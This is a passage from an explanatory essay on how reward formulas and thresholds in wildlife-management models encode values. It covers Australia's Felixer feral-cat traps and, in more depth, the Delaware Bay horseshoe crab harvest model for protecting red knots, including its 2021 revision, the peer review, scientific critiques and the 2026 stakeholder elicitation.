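Georgie Purcell, an Animal Justice Party member of Victoria's upper house, told the Parliament of Victoria (2025) that the effects of 1080 include vomiting, convulsions and haemorrhaging, and that it has no known antidote. At Sturt, four tracked cats stopped moving between 1.5 and 7 hours after the trap fired. These times give a rough limit on how long the cats suffered, but don't show how much of that time they were in pain.

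If S is the harm of the cat's suffering and death, the threshold becomes L/(V − S + L). With V = 1, L = 9 and S = 0.5, it rises from 0.9 to about 0.95. If S is greater than V, no shot is justified, even when the animal is certainly a cat. Someone who thinks people have no right to kill one animal for the sake of another would reject the calculation and treat not killing as a constraint.

Cats also cause suffering to the animals they hunt. A person who cares only about reducing pain could support the traps if each death spared enough prey, which depends partly on whether another cat takes the dead one's place. Purcell argues that new cats move in, so killing achieves nothing in the long run. The fenced trial is evidence against this as a general rule, though the warning from Western Australia partly supports it for open country. Purcell prefers contraceptive vaccines, but a sterile cat keeps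 hunting until it dies and new cats can move in just as easily, so contraception would have to reach most cats over a wide area.

Purcell also fears that the poison will spread to animals that touch or eat a dead cat. Scavengers could reach all the carcasses found at Sturt. Pedler and colleagues call for tests of how much 1080 remains in and on the bodies. The value of L is incomplete until someone does those tests.

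### Pets, foxes and dingoes

A trap with a perfect cat detector would still fire at a pet cat. For an owner, p should be the probability that the animal is a feral cat, which the trap can't determine from its shape. The usual safeguards are warning signs, notices to neighbours and a Bluetooth tag for the pet that switches the trap off, but the tag helps only if the owner knows about it. On Sydney's Northern Beaches, where pet owners have campaigned against 1080, the council voted to ban it, according to Northside Living News' *‘No animal should suffer the torture that Bo did’*. A councillor objected that 1080 doesn't distinguish between a fox, a bandicoot and a pet. That is a stronger argument against poisoned bait than against the Felixer, which is designed to distinguish them.

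The Victorian test counted foxes, another introduced predator, as correct targets. In Western Australia, anyone who wants to use a Felixer on foxes must first seek advice from an animal ethics committee, according to *Felixer grooming traps*, a page by the state's feral cat working group (WAFCWG).

People disagree more sharply about dingoes. Many sheep farmers want them dead, while many conservationists value them as native predators that may keep foxes and cats in check. The national guidance forbids poison in the traps where dingoes are protected and have young pups. At Sturt, dingoes passed the traps 52 times, and the traps never fired at them. Whoever sets L decides whether shooting a dingo would count as a harm or a benefit. In Victoria, the government itself uses 1080 against dingoes, as Purcell complained in another speech to the Parliament of Victoria (2025).

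### Where the traps are legal

By July 2023 people had deployed more than 180 Felixers across Australia, many of them in trials. In one trial, the Peel-Harvey Catchment Council (2023) tested the traps on private farmland around the Dryandra woodland in Western Australia. The state requires four weeks of photographs before anyone loads poison, twice the national minimum. The NSW EPA's *Pesticide Control 1080 Felixer Cartridge Order 2022* (2022) authorized the poison cartridges in New South Wales in December 2022, and the national pesticide regulator approved them at about the same time.

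Victoria took longer to allow the traps. In August 2023 a minister told the Parliament of Victoria (2023) that the state did not allow 1080 for feral cats and that the Felixer was not part of its cat strategy. The conservation group VNPA (2024) urged the government to lift the ban for parks, islands and places where endangered species were recovering. Dempster reports in *New Felixer Cartridge Approved to Control Feral Cats in Victoria* that the government authorized the traps in November 2025, on specified public land and with a permit for each use. In December, Purcell asked the environment minister to revoke the approval.

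### Dead cats or living marsupials

The South Australian and Sturt trials measured how many cats the traps fired at and how cat numbers or activity changed. Neither measured whether native animals recovered as a result, though that recovery is the purpose of killing the cats.

The two objectives can favour different places. In the partly fenced area at Sturt, the traps cost A$274 to A$597 for each cat they fired at, about the same as a professional shooter. When a cat got into a nearby predator-free reserve, the traps took 30 days and A$8,210 to kill it, up to 30 times the cost per cat in the partly fenced area. But a single cat can do great damage in a reserve full of animals that rarely meet predators, so this may have been the most valuable kill of the trial. An agency that made the number of dead cats its target would leave the traps outside the reserve, an example of Goodhart's law.

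Managers at Sturt keep a few cats in the partly fenced area so that bilbies and other reintroduced mammals will evolve better defences against predators. V is therefore positive when cats are common and negative when there are too few, so the right threshold depends on how many remain.

The traps photograph whatever passes, including 5,519 small rodents at Sturt, so they could also help to monitor native animals. A rise in those counts would not by itself show that the traps were responsible, because desert rodents multiply after good rain regardless of cat control. A convincing trial would have to compare several areas with and without traps through the same wet and dry years.

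## The harvest model for horseshoe crabs and red knots in Delaware Bay

More horseshoe crabs spawn in Delaware Bay, on the Atlantic coast of the United States, than anywhere else in the world. Each May, red knots stop there to eat the crabs' eggs. These shorebirds winter as far south as Argentina and can double their weight in the bay before flying on to the Arctic to breed. Fishers also catch the crabs as bait for eels and conch (large sea snails), and eel fishers prefer females. In the 1990s the bait catch grew quickly and the number of crabs fell. The US government listed this subspecies of red knot as threatened in 2014, partly because the birds had less to eat.

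The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission (ASMFC), through which coastal states manage their shared fisheries, has used a model to set the region's crab quotas since the 2013 season. Unlike the Felixer, the model is only advisory, and the commission's board can reject its recommendations. The model's objective has to weigh harvesting crabs for bait against conserving red knots, and a 2021 revision changed how it weighs them.

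### Adaptive management and the mallard

The commission uses adaptive management. Each year, managers predict a quota's effects with a model, set the quota, count the animals afterwards and correct the model before they decide again.

The best-known precedent is mallard hunting, for which the US Fish and Wildlife Service has set rules this way since 1995. It began with four models, which differed in whether hunting adds to natural deaths or partly replaces them, and in how much crowding slows breeding. Each year it compared their forecasts with a count of the ducks and gave more weight to the more accurate models.

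The mallard program aims for the largest total harvest over the long run, but each duck shot counts for proportionally less if the models predict that the population will fall below a goal of about 8.5 million. At a predicted 6.8 million, for example, each duck shot counts as 0.8 of a duck. The best policy therefore becomes more cautious as ducks become scarcer, with no sudden cutoff.

### The 2009 objective

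McGowan, Smith and colleagues built the first Delaware Bay model with committees of crab and shorebird specialists, and described it in *A Framework for Adaptive Management of Horseshoe Crab Harvest* (2009). The committees first proposed to maximize the harvest as long as 90 percent of early-arriving knots reached 180 grams, roughly the weight a knot needs for the flight to the Arctic, by 28 May. They decided to use the numbers of birds and crabs instead, because "early-arriving" was hard to define and the percentage was very hard to measure.

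In the new objective, catching female crabs had value only if there were enough knots, or if there were so many female crabs that food was unlikely to limit the birds. For crabs, the committees set the threshold at 11.2 million females, 80 percent of what they thought the bay could support. For knots, they considered 30,000 and then chose 45,000 because it was closer to past numbers. Later versions use 81,900, probably because the commission switched from the peak single-day count to an estimate of all the birds that pass through in a season.

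The reward for a year was

2 × females caught × u_f + males caught × u_m

The factor of 2 reflected the higher market price of females. The multiplier u_f was 1 if either threshold was met and 0 otherwise. The multiplier u_m depended on the sex ratio on the spawning beaches. It was 0 when there were two or fewer males per female and rose to 1 at three, because a shortage of males would leave eggs unfertilized.

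Managers could choose among five options. Here is what each is worth in one year, in thousands of points, when males are plentiful.

| Option | Males caught | Females caught | Reward if u_f = 1 | Reward if u_f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| 3 | 500,000 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 4 | 280,000 | 140,000 | 560 | 280 |
| 5 | 420,000 | 210,000 | 840 | 420 |

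The committees had removed a sixth option, with 330,000 females, because they thought it politically impossible.

The model had no rule against catching females, but when female harvest was worth nothing, option 3 scored best, which had the same effect as a ban. Once either threshold was met, the best choice switched directly to option 5. Options 2 and 4 were rarely the best choice in simulations, because even the largest catches on the list were too small to reduce the crab population much. The model assigned no value to the knots themselves, so they mattered only because enough of them would give value to the female catch.

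### Dynamic programming

Crabs caught now will not breed later, so a planner has to consider future rewards as well as this year's. Dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, does this by working backwards from the last year.

Suppose a stock is either high or low. Fishing a high stock earns 5 and leaves it low the next year. Fishing a low stock earns 1 and keeps it low. A year without fishing earns nothing and makes the stock high. In the final year, fishing is always best and earns 5 or 1, depending on the stock. With two years left and a low stock, fishing now earns 1 and leaves a low stock worth 1, for a total of 2. Waiting earns nothing now but leaves a high stock worth 5, so waiting is better. The planner can then use these two-year values to solve the problem for three years, and so on. The result is a table with the best action for every state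 of the stock. The 2009 model used stochastic dynamic programming, in which the next state depends partly on chance, so the planner averages over the possible next states.

The table grows very quickly as the model tracks more numbers. The 2009 model tracked six, four for crabs of different stages or sexes and two for knots of different ages. If each has ten possible levels, there are a million combinations. That is one reason McGowan and colleagues limited managers to a few fixed options.

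They also wanted the model to learn, so it included three accounts of how crabs affect knots: crabs had no effect, they affected only how many young the birds raised, or they affected adult survival as well. The committee gave each account a weight, which managers were supposed to revise as data came in. *2021 Revision to the Adaptive Resource Management Framework and Peer Review Report* (Sweka, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) states that nobody ever revised the weights, so the model lacked the updating that distinguishes adaptive management from ordinary planning. Neither threshold was met in those years, and the model recommended option 3 every time.

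### New population models

By 2021 the old software no longer worked on any current operating system, and it could not have handled a newer crab model anyway. Crabs take about ten years to mature, so the number of new adults depends on how many adults there were nine or ten years earlier. A conventional dynamic program would have to track the number of adults in each of the years in between, and each extra variable with ten levels makes its table of possible states ten times as large.

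Sweka and colleagues replaced most of the system. They estimated the number of crabs by combining three trawl surveys with records of the crabs people remove, including those caught for bait, those caught accidentally and those that die after drug companies take some of their blood to test medicines for contamination. For 2019, they estimated 9.4 million adult females and 21.9 million adult males.

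The red knot analysis combined counts with almost 180,000 sightings of 12,134 marked birds. On average, 93 percent of adult birds survived each year. Survival was slightly higher when there were more female crabs. In the published equation, a tenfold increase in female crabs would raise survival from 93 to about 95 percent. The analysis showed no clear link between crabs and the number of young birds joining the population.

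In the crab model, raising the catch from zero to the maximum lowered the long-run number of crabs by only 5 to 6 percent. According to the survival equation, a drop of that size reduces the knots' yearly survival by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A program that relies on these two models will therefore calculate that catching crabs within the existing limits does almost no harm to the knots, whatever value the objective gives to birds. Critics dispute the science behind the modeled link between crabs and knots.

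### How the program finds a harvest rule

The revised model uses approximate dynamic programming. It starts with a formula that turns the current numbers of crabs and birds into a quota, then searches for the settings that make the formula perform best. This avoids working out the best action for every possible state.

The formula uses S-shaped curves. For a population of size s, the curve is

η = 1 / (1 + e^(α(β − s)))

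where β is the population at which the curve reaches one half and α sets how steeply it rises. There is one curve for male crabs, one for females and one for knots, which makes six settings in all. The male quota is 500,000 × η_m, and the female quota is

210,000 × (η_f + η_k − η_f η_k)

where η_f comes from the number of female crabs and η_k from the number of knots. If η_f is 0.6 and η_k is 0.2, the bracket comes to 0.68 and the quota is 142,800 females. A high value on either curve is enough for a large quota, so the formula keeps something of the "either birds or crabs" rule of 2009.

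The search for the six settings goes like this:

1. The program proposes a set of values for them.
2. It simulates 10,000 possible futures, each 100 years long. Every year the formula sets the catch, the populations respond, and the program records a reward. Births and survival vary at random, and the simulations also draw on a range of plausible values for how the birds respond to crabs.
3. It adds up the rewards in each future and averages the totals.
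4. It changes the settings and tries again, keeping and recombining the sets that score well.

The last step uses a genetic algorithm, a search method modeled on biological evolution, to look for a good harvest rule. A full search took about two hours. The algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the best possible rule, and it considers only rules that fit the S-shaped formula. The model doesn't discount future rewards, so a reward in year 100 counts as much as one next year.

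This trial and error in simulation resembles CAPTAIN's reinforcement learning, although CAPTAIN's decision rule is a neural network. The Delaware Bay rule is simple enough to draw on a chart, so anyone can read off the recommended harvest for a given number of crabs and birds. New surveys of the bay can improve the population models, but staff must then run the search again.

Staff then set each year's quota simply by entering the latest estimates of the crab and red knot populations into the formula.

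### The 2021 reward

The revised reward for a year is

r = u_h + u_k + u_h u_k

where u_h is the utility of the crab harvest and u_k the utility of the knots, each between 0 and 1. The crab utility keeps the 2:1 value of females to males and divides the value of the catch by its maximum:

u_h = (2 × females + males) / (2 × 210,000 + 500,000)

Catching 500,000 males and no females gives 500,000 / 920,000, or about 0.54.

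| Crab utility | Knot utility | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

A plain sum would score the first three rows equally. The product adds 0.25 to the third, so a balanced outcome scores higher than one that does well on one goal and fails on the other. But when either utility is zero, the product is also zero and the reward is just the other utility.

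The knot utility is 0 until the number of birds reaches 73,710, which is 90 percent of the 81,900 threshold. It then rises in a straight line to 1 at the threshold and stays there. About 45,000 knots a year had passed through the bay since 2011, so their utility was 0 and the term meant to encourage balance added nothing.

### Losses far below the threshold

Sweka and colleagues considered two curves for the knots. The one they rejected rises in a straight line from 0 birds to 81,900.

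| Knots | Utility on the adopted curve | Utility on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 45,000 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 73,710 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 77,805 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 81,900 or more | 1 | 1 |

If the population fell from 45,000 to 20,000, utility would drop by 0.31 points a year under the straight line but would not change under the adopted curve, where it is already 0. The decline can still reduce the total under the adopted curve, because a smaller population would take longer to reach 73,710 in the simulation and might never get there. But preventing the decline adds no reward in futures where the population stays below that level anyway. In the middle of the range of simulated futures, the population reached about 100,000 after a century even with the harvest, so harvesting less would add little reward there either.

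The committees chose the steep curve because it was closer to the 2009 version, in which female harvest had no value until the birds reached their threshold. I think this was a mistake, because the curve's effect depends on where it appears in the formula. A near-vertical step was very protective in 2009 because it removed the value of catching females when there were few birds. In 2021, having few birds only meant that the birds earned no points, so losing more of them did not lower the score.

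### From a condition to a term in a sum

The larger change was to the value of the crabs. The 2009 formula multiplied the female catch by 0 whenever both species were below their thresholds. In the 2021 formula, each extra unit of crab utility adds 1 + u_k to the reward, or 2 when knots are plentiful and 1 when they are scarce.

Given the estimates for 2019, the old model recommended harvesting 500,000 males and no females, while the revised model recommended the same number of males and 144,803 females. With the knot utility at 0, adding those females raises that year's reward from 0.54 to 0.86, and the simulated harm to future crabs and birds was too small to offset the gain.

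The written objective had meanwhile become more protective. Managers were now supposed to ensure that crab numbers were "not limiting the red knot stopover population or slowing recovery". Someone who read only that objective would not have expected the reward to assign value to harvesting female crabs while the number of birds was far below its threshold.

Sweka and colleagues abandoned the old condition partly because a cutoff that moves the female quota from 0 to 210,000 when the population estimate changes by one crab is hard to defend. Paul Fackler, an economist who advised them, also warned that the cutoff might stop the program from finding the best policy. They also argued that the old rule was close to allowing female harvest anyway. The new model's estimate of how many crabs the bay can support would lower the crab threshold to 10.6 million females, which the estimated population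 had passed in 2013, 2016 and 2017. The old rule would then have recommended the full 210,000.

The point about the cutoff is fair, but two of those three years are weak evidence. The only survey designed for horseshoe crabs had lost its funding for several years, and without it the model estimated 9.6 million newly mature females in 2013 and only two animals in 2014. In any case, the mallard program shows that a harvest can lose value gradually as a population declines, so the commission could have removed the sudden jump and still made female crabs worth little while knots were scarce.

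The harvest formula also cannot produce a quota of zero, because its S-shaped curves approach 0 without reaching it. Compass Resource Management's *Delaware Bay Horseshoe Crab Adaptive Resource Management Framework* (2026) reports that people raised this in public comments on the revision. If both η_f and η_k were 0.05, the female quota would still be about 20,000. Sweka and colleagues chose these curves because smooth formulas are easier to optimize, but this ruled out a female quota of zero, which the commission had chosen every year. They suggested that managers could round quotas down to a multiple of 50,000, mainly to keep them steady from year to year, which would turn a very small quota into zero. In 2026 stakeholders recommended adding a minimum number of crabs for any female harvest.

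The firmest limits on the catch are the caps of 500,000 males and 210,000 females, which the 2021 model took from the 2009 options. The recommended 144,803 females were about 1.5 percent of the adult females in the bay, and roughly a quarter of adults die of natural causes every year. When the researchers raised both caps to 2 million as a test, the program selected heavy harvests and the number of crabs fell considerably, while the knots declined only modestly. The reward would therefore not have kept the catch small without the caps, which came from a list of options that people had drawn up partly by asking what was politically possible.

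### The peer review

Four outside scientists reviewed the revision over three days in November 2021 and concluded that it was suitable for advising managers. They praised the new knot model as a significant improvement and agreed that female harvest should increase gradually instead of jumping at a threshold.

The reviewers also asked that the simulations draw the yearly number of new adult crabs from the full record from 2003, instead of only from 2013 to 2019, when recruitment was unusually high. With the longer record, the typical number of female crabs after 100 simulated years fell from 12.3 million to 7.3 million, and the number of knots fell from about 128,000 to 100,000.

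Sweka and colleagues expected these more pessimistic forecasts to make the harvest rule more cautious. The new rule was less likely to recommend the maximum harvest for females, but its curves were also flatter, so it recommended moderate catches even when crabs and birds were scarce. The female quota for 2019 rose from 138,243 to 144,803. They had also corrected one of the trawl surveys, so the change in recruitment may not explain all of this. Similarly, in an earlier test, adding a little uncertainty about future recruitment lowered the recommended harvest, but adding more raised it at low populations.

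The reviewers wanted more work on uncertainty. Three recent estimates of annual adult knot survival ranged from 89 to 94 percent. That is a large difference for a long-lived bird, since almost twice as many adults die each year at 89 percent as at 94 percent. The reviewers suggested calculating how much harvest decisions would improve if managers knew the true figures, which would show what research is worth paying for. They also urged the researchers to add the very low bird counts from 2020 and 2021, and to update the models every year at first.

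The reviewers found that the new reward formula brought back female harvest because it allowed a female catch even when the knot utility was zero. The knot utility curve within the formula did not have this effect by itself. They accepted the formula on condition that it reflected what stakeholders wanted, and described its shape as a value judgement. Stakeholders had stated their wishes in 2009, and the researchers had not been able to bring a representative group together again for the revision. The reviewers told the researchers to consider whether the new formula still matched those wishes. The commission accepted the model for use in January 2022, and the model's recommendation to catch females soon led to a public dispute.

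## How the Delaware Bay model's values were disputed and revised

The commission's horseshoe crab board adopted the revised model in 2022. Since November of that year, the model has recommended a limited catch of females, but the board has set the female quota at zero every time. For both 2025 and 2026, the model recommended a catch of 175,000 females, about 0.9 percent of the adult females in the bay by the latest estimate.

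The public comments overwhelmingly supported the board. Defenders of Wildlife, which campaigned against the harvest, counts more than 34,000 people who wrote in favour of protecting females. Conservation groups also argued that a female harvest could violate the Endangered Species Act.

In July 2024 the commission held a workshop for fishers, conservationists, scientists and companies that use crab blood. Participants asked for a male-only harvest while the commission looked for ways to bring the model closer to people's values. At its October 2025 meeting, the board set male-only quotas for 2026 and 2027, but a motion to add 2028 failed, according to ASMFC's *Horseshoe Crab Management Board* (2026).

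Refusing the advice hurt fishers fairly little. According to ASMFC's *Horseshoe Crab Board Sets Male-Only Bait Harvest Specifications*, the board gave Maryland and Virginia two extra males for each female they lost. Demand for bait has been weak since about 2020, and catches have stayed well below the limits. New Jersey holds more than a third of the male quota but has banned the bait harvest since 2008.

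### Shoemaker's critique and the reply

The model's most prominent scientific critic is Kevin Shoemaker, a population ecologist at the University of Nevada, Reno. He reviewed it in 2022 for Earthjustice, an environmental law organization that represents conservation groups. He argued that the model overestimates how many adult knots survive each year and so makes the population look more resilient than it is.

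He also objected that the model measures the birds' food by the number of female crabs instead of the density of eggs on the beaches. If that number is a noisy measure of the food supply, the analysis will find a weak link between crabs and birds even if the real link is strong. In a simple regression, when half the variation in a measurement is random error, the estimated effect is about half its true size. Shoemaker concluded that the model could hardly predict serious harm to the knots, even if the crab population collapsed.

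The modelers replied that their survival estimate agreed with other studies of red knots, and that egg counts vary too much to replace the crab surveys. They regarded the weak link as a finding from the data, and outside reviewers had accepted the analysis.

The model allows for some harm to knots if the crab population collapses. If its survival equation still held after a 90 percent fall in female crabs, the knots' yearly survival would drop from 93 to about 90 percent. Deaths would rise from 7 to about 10 in every 100 birds a year, which is serious for a bird that breeds slowly. But ASMFC's *Horseshoe Crab Adaptive Resource Management (ARM) Framework Stakeholder Workshop* (2026), the guide for a later workshop, explains that the simulations never predicted a crab population low enough to affect knot survival significantly.

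Shoemaker's point about food is stronger than the one about survival. Because the model also has to match the yearly counts of birds, a higher estimate of young birds joining the population would partly offset a lower survival estimate. The model has no similar correction for a poor measure of food. The sightings of marked birds also come from years after the crabs had declined, so they contain little information about how knots do when eggs are plentiful.

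The crab surveys also have problems. In 2022 the Virginia Tech trawl, the only survey designed for horseshoe crabs, recorded no newly mature females. The crew had a large catch to process and probably classed some of these females as immature. The modelers filled the gap with an estimate based on the number of newly mature males a year earlier, because males mature a year sooner and the two groups hatched in the same year. This was a sensible repair, and the crew has since corrected its method, but one of the model's main inputs was partly an estimate for several years.

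Supporters of the model point out that crab numbers have risen strongly while it has been in use. The estimated number of adult females rose from 9.4 million in 2019 to 19.4 million in 2024, although the margin of error is wide. But the board allowed no female harvest in those years, so the increase can't show what a female harvest would do. Even if the board allowed a catch of 1 percent, the effect would probably be too small to distinguish from survey error.

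### Objections to the forecasts and to the values

Shoemaker's objections are about predictions, and better data could in principle settle them. Other people would oppose a female harvest even if every forecast were correct. Some think nobody should catch an animal that a threatened bird depends on, at least until the bird recovers. Others value female crabs for reasons the model doesn't include, such as the food their eggs provide for fish. Appealing to the Endangered Species Act would make protection a constraint on the harvest.

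Precaution involves both scientific and value judgments. Suppose harvesting female horseshoe crabs brings a benefit G, and there is a chance p that the model is wrong and the harvest does serious harm H. On average, the harvest is worthwhile only if G is greater than p × H. If p is 0.1, the harm must be less than ten times the benefit. Scientists can argue about p, but the sizes of G and H depend on what people value. Someone who gives a small chance of disaster more weight than this average does would want stricter rules.

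At a workshop in January 2026, every participant had to suggest arguments for and against a female harvest, regardless of their own view. Arguments for it included the small catch, fishing families' income and the work of throwing females back. Participants also warned that closing the bay could push the harvest to other regions. Arguments against it included habitat loss, climate change and the value of the eggs to other wildlife.

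### How the elicitation worked

The commission hired Compass Resource Management, a Canadian consultancy, to run an elicitation that included the workshop. Fourteen people from six groups took part. Seven had a commercial interest in the crabs (three bait fishers, two bait dealers and two people from the biomedical industry), and seven came from conservation (three from ecosystem groups, two from horseshoe crab groups and two from shorebird groups).

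The consultants interviewed each group and held two online lessons about the model before the two-day workshop in Ocean City, Maryland. For each question, participants first answered individually through an online tool. The facilitator then displayed all the answers and their average, participants explained why they differed, and anyone could revise their answer. This resembles the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s to pool expert forecasts. Answering alone first makes it harder for the most confident speaker to sway the others.

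Technical committees reviewed the results in February. In April the participants voted on the final proposals, choosing "endorse", "accept" (meaning they could live with it) or "oppose".

| Part of the model | Before | Recommendation | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a female crab | 2 males | 2.65 males | Five fishers and dealers |
| Largest possible catch | 500,000 males and 210,000 females | No change | No agreement on a new limit |
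| Female quota at low numbers | Never exactly zero | Zero below 7 million females | Members of the technical committees |
| Value of the knots | Jumps from 0 to 1 just below 81,900 birds | Rises gradually | Seven conservation participants |
| Reward formula | Crab utility + knot utility + their product | No change | Near agreement, with one participant opposed |

To value the crabs, participants estimated how many males would be worth as much as one female in the bait market over the next five years. Each gave lowest and highest plausible figures, a best estimate and a level of confidence. The two biomedical participants answered 1, because both sexes yield the same amount of blood. The fishers and dealers gave best estimates between about 2 and 3, with a median of 2.65, because females are bigger, each can bait more traps, and they work better for catching eels and conch. All participants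 agreed to use only the fishers' and dealers' answers, since this part of the formula is about bait.

Seven people from the conservation groups rated how satisfied they would be, from 0 to 100, with red knot populations of different sizes, from zero to 152,900. They first answered in general terms, then again for the year 2050, with the current population of about 40,000 to 50,000 as the starting point. They preferred the second set of answers because it better expressed their wish to avoid further losses. The modelers took the median rating at five population sizes and joined the points into a curve.

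Eight people voted on that curve. All eight accepted it and nobody endorsed it.

### What the new numbers do to the score

Under the new curve, a drop in bird numbers from today's level lowers the score, which corrects the old curve's main fault. The model still may not recommend harvesting fewer female crabs, and the other changes could lead it to recommend more.

With a female worth 2.65 males, the largest possible catch has a value of 2.65 × 210,000 + 500,000 = 1,056,500. Catching only males gives a crab utility of 500,000 / 1,056,500, or 0.47, compared with 0.54 under the old ratio. Adding 175,000 females raises the utility by 0.44 instead of 0.38.

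The product in the reward formula increases this further, because the knots' utility is no longer 0 at their current numbers. If that utility is 0.4, the female catch adds 0.44 × (1 + 0.4) = 0.61 to the year's reward, about 60 percent more than before the revision. To cancel that gain within the year, the catch would have to reduce the knots' utility from 0.4 to about 0.08.

The model does not predict such losses, so a curve that penalizes losses more heavily has little effect on the harvest it recommends. Only a new run can show the result, because the full calculation covers 100 years and has to search again for the best harvest rule. But a conservationist who accepted the new curve to get a smaller female quota might not get one.

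The new curve also greatly changed what the weights on crabs and knots meant, although the weights themselves stayed the same. The workshop guide recommended keeping them at 1:1 and asked whether anyone saw a reason to change this. Under the old curve, equal weights meant that going from no catch to the largest catch was worth as much as going from 73,710 knots to 81,900. If the new curve runs from 0 to 1 over its whole range, the same increase in catch is worth as much as going from no knots to about 150,000.

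Decision analysts handle this with swing weighting, in which they ask people to compare the two full ranges and say how much more they want one improvement than the other. The new curve is a good reason to ask that question again.

### A threshold of 7 million crabs

The zero-harvest rule addresses the complaint that the harvest formula could never produce a quota of zero. Workshop participants discussed how such a rule might work but didn't set the number. Members of the technical committees set it later, after looking at a list of benchmarks. The median of their answers was 7 million.

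| Adult females (millions) | What the figure is |
|---|---|
| 3.8 | The lowest estimate in the model's record, for 2006 |
| 6.3 | An estimate from tagged crabs in 2003 |
| 7.8 | The level the model predicts in the long run with no bait harvest |
| 11.2 | The threshold in the 2009 model |
| 12.7 | The average for 2017 to 2024 |
| 19.4 | The estimate for 2024 |

Two participants at first opposed the 7 million figure because the population would have to fall by almost two-thirds before the rule applied, and they wanted more allowance for errors in the estimates. The facilitators reminded the group that the model had no threshold, then asked whether people would support 7 million for the near term. All nine who voted endorsed or accepted it, though at least two did so only as a temporary measure. The vote shows that people preferred 7 million to having no threshold, but not that they agreed it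 was enough.

The committees' figure is easier to defend when judged by the model's own forecast. If the population tends towards 7.8 million even without a bait harvest, a threshold of 7 million would stop the female catch in many simulated years. It would also have stopped the catch in 2003 and 2006, when concern about the knots was greatest. But the forecast and the latest estimate seem unlikely to both be good guides to what the bay supports. Either the crabs are about to decline steeply, or the forecast is too low, or the surveys have overestimated the recent increase. The right threshold depends heavily on which of these is true.

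The committees' members know the crab data better than anyone, but deciding how low a population may fall before fishing stops also requires a judgement about acceptable risk. The conservation participants who wanted a higher threshold were as well placed as the committees to make that judgement.

Unlike the 2009 thresholds, the rule refers only to crabs. If the number of red knots fell to 10,000 while there were 8 million female crabs, the rule would not stop the female harvest.

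### Which red knot population is the baseline?

The workshop's list of population sizes included several possible baselines. The average for 2011 to 2024 was about 46,000 knots. The earliest figure, for 1981 to 1983, was about 127,700, and the highest published estimate was 152,900, for 1989. The accepted question started from the present population, which is roughly a third of the number in the early 1980s.

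This could be a case of shifting baseline syndrome. Participants described today's numbers as relatively stable over ten years, which can easily make them seem normal. A count of 60,000 birds is a gain to someone who starts from 45,000, but it is less than half of the 127,700 the bay once had. WHYY's *Red knot populations improve slightly along Delaware Bay* reports that biologists saw more knots in 2026, but that numbers are still far below pre-2000s levels.

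The starting point matters because people usually feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called loss aversion. Here are two invented sets of answers from the same person.

| Knots in 2050 | Satisfaction, starting from today | Satisfaction, starting from the 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 45,000 | 50 | 20 |
| 82,000 | 75 | 50 |
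| 128,000 | 90 | 95 |

If today's population is the baseline, a fall from 45,000 to 20,000 lowers the score by 40 points, and a full recovery to 128,000 raises it by 40. If the 1980s population is the baseline, the fall lowers the score by only 15 points and the recovery raises it by 75. The historical baseline gives managers more reason to rebuild the population but less reason to prevent a further decline, because the present population already counts as a failure.

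The best argument for the question the group accepted is that its members wanted above all to avoid losing more birds, and a curve that is steep just below today's numbers reflects that priority. They also knew about the older figures, which were on the list in front of them. They rated populations up to 152,900, so a recovery beyond 81,900 can earn points, which it could not do on the old curve.

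Today's stopover population also falls within the benchmark list's range of estimates, 40,750 to 66,000, for the smallest stopover population compatible with the federal recovery criteria. This may mean that the present is a reasonable reference point, or that the official standard has shifted as well.

The historical figures are less certain than they look, because they come from older methods and analysts had to adjust the 1980s counts for birds that arrived after others had left. People had also altered the bay long before the 1980s. They took crabs by the million for fertilizer in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and nobody knows how many knots visited before that harvest.

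The group's answers look more like a considered view of risk than forgetfulness. The framing is still worth testing, because a 100-year model shouldn't depend too much on which decade supplied the starting point. A return to 127,700 birds by 2050 would take growth of about 3.5 percent a year from the 2025 estimate of 54,000. That is ambitious, but it isn't a reason to leave out the 1980s when asking the group. The modelers could run the model with the first-round answers, which did not start from today's population, and see whether the recommended harvest changes.

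### Few answers and missing values

At the workshop the group agreed to use the average of its answers, but the modelers later used medians, which the participants then accepted. A median keeps one extreme answer from skewing a small group's result, but it doesn't reflect how far the other answers are from the middle one. If four people rate 45,000 knots at 50 and three rate them at 10, the median is 50 and the average is about 33. If the three lowered their ratings to 0, the median would still be 50.

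The small number of people matters less for the crabs, because a male-only catch has a utility of 0.54 if a female is worth 2 males and 0.44 if she is worth 3. For the knots, seven people's satisfaction now stands for that of everyone who wants the birds to survive, including the thousands who wrote to the commission and the people in the Arctic and South America who share the birds. More participants would have made the satisfaction curve more representative, but it would be hard to derive one from the 34,000 comments, because most people who oppose a female harvest have never thought about how much more they would like 66,000 knots than 46,000.

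Participants proposed adding terms to the formula for habitat, other shorebirds and the female crabs left in the water, whose eggs feed fish. Staff replied that any new term had to be measurable, predictable with a model and within the scope of the framework. Supporters of the existing formula added that knots are a good indicator for the rest of the ecosystem and that some proposed terms overlap with those already included.

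These are real obstacles, but leaving a value out gives it a weight of zero, which is almost certainly too low. Some participants suggested giving the knots extra weight to stand in for the missing values, and the one person who opposed the reward formula in the final vote wanted either this or a term for crab numbers. Raising the crab threshold would be another way to account for the missing values, and people could decide that more females should stay in the bay without modeling how many fish the eggs feed.

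ASMFC's *Horseshoe Crab Adaptive Resource Management in the Delaware Bay Region* (2026) lists the population models and the basic structure of the framework as outside the scope of the process. This was the largest exclusion. It limited the workshop to questions its participants could answer, but it also meant that no result could satisfy people who distrusted the forecasts.

In the final poll, three of 11 respondents opposed using the model's recommendations if these included a female harvest, five accepted this and three endorsed it. The opponents gave no reasons in the poll. Other discussions suggest that they wanted more caution, a thriving ecosystem or better science, so the poll doesn't show whether they distrusted the predictions or disagreed about values. Asking each opponent whether they would change their mind if the forecasts proved accurate would have shown this.

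Participants proposed ways to continue the scientific argument, including a working session on egg density between the modelers and their critics. That session may help resolve the dispute more than further adjustments to the curves would, because a stronger link between crabs and birds would give the new knot curve much more influence.

### What the board did next

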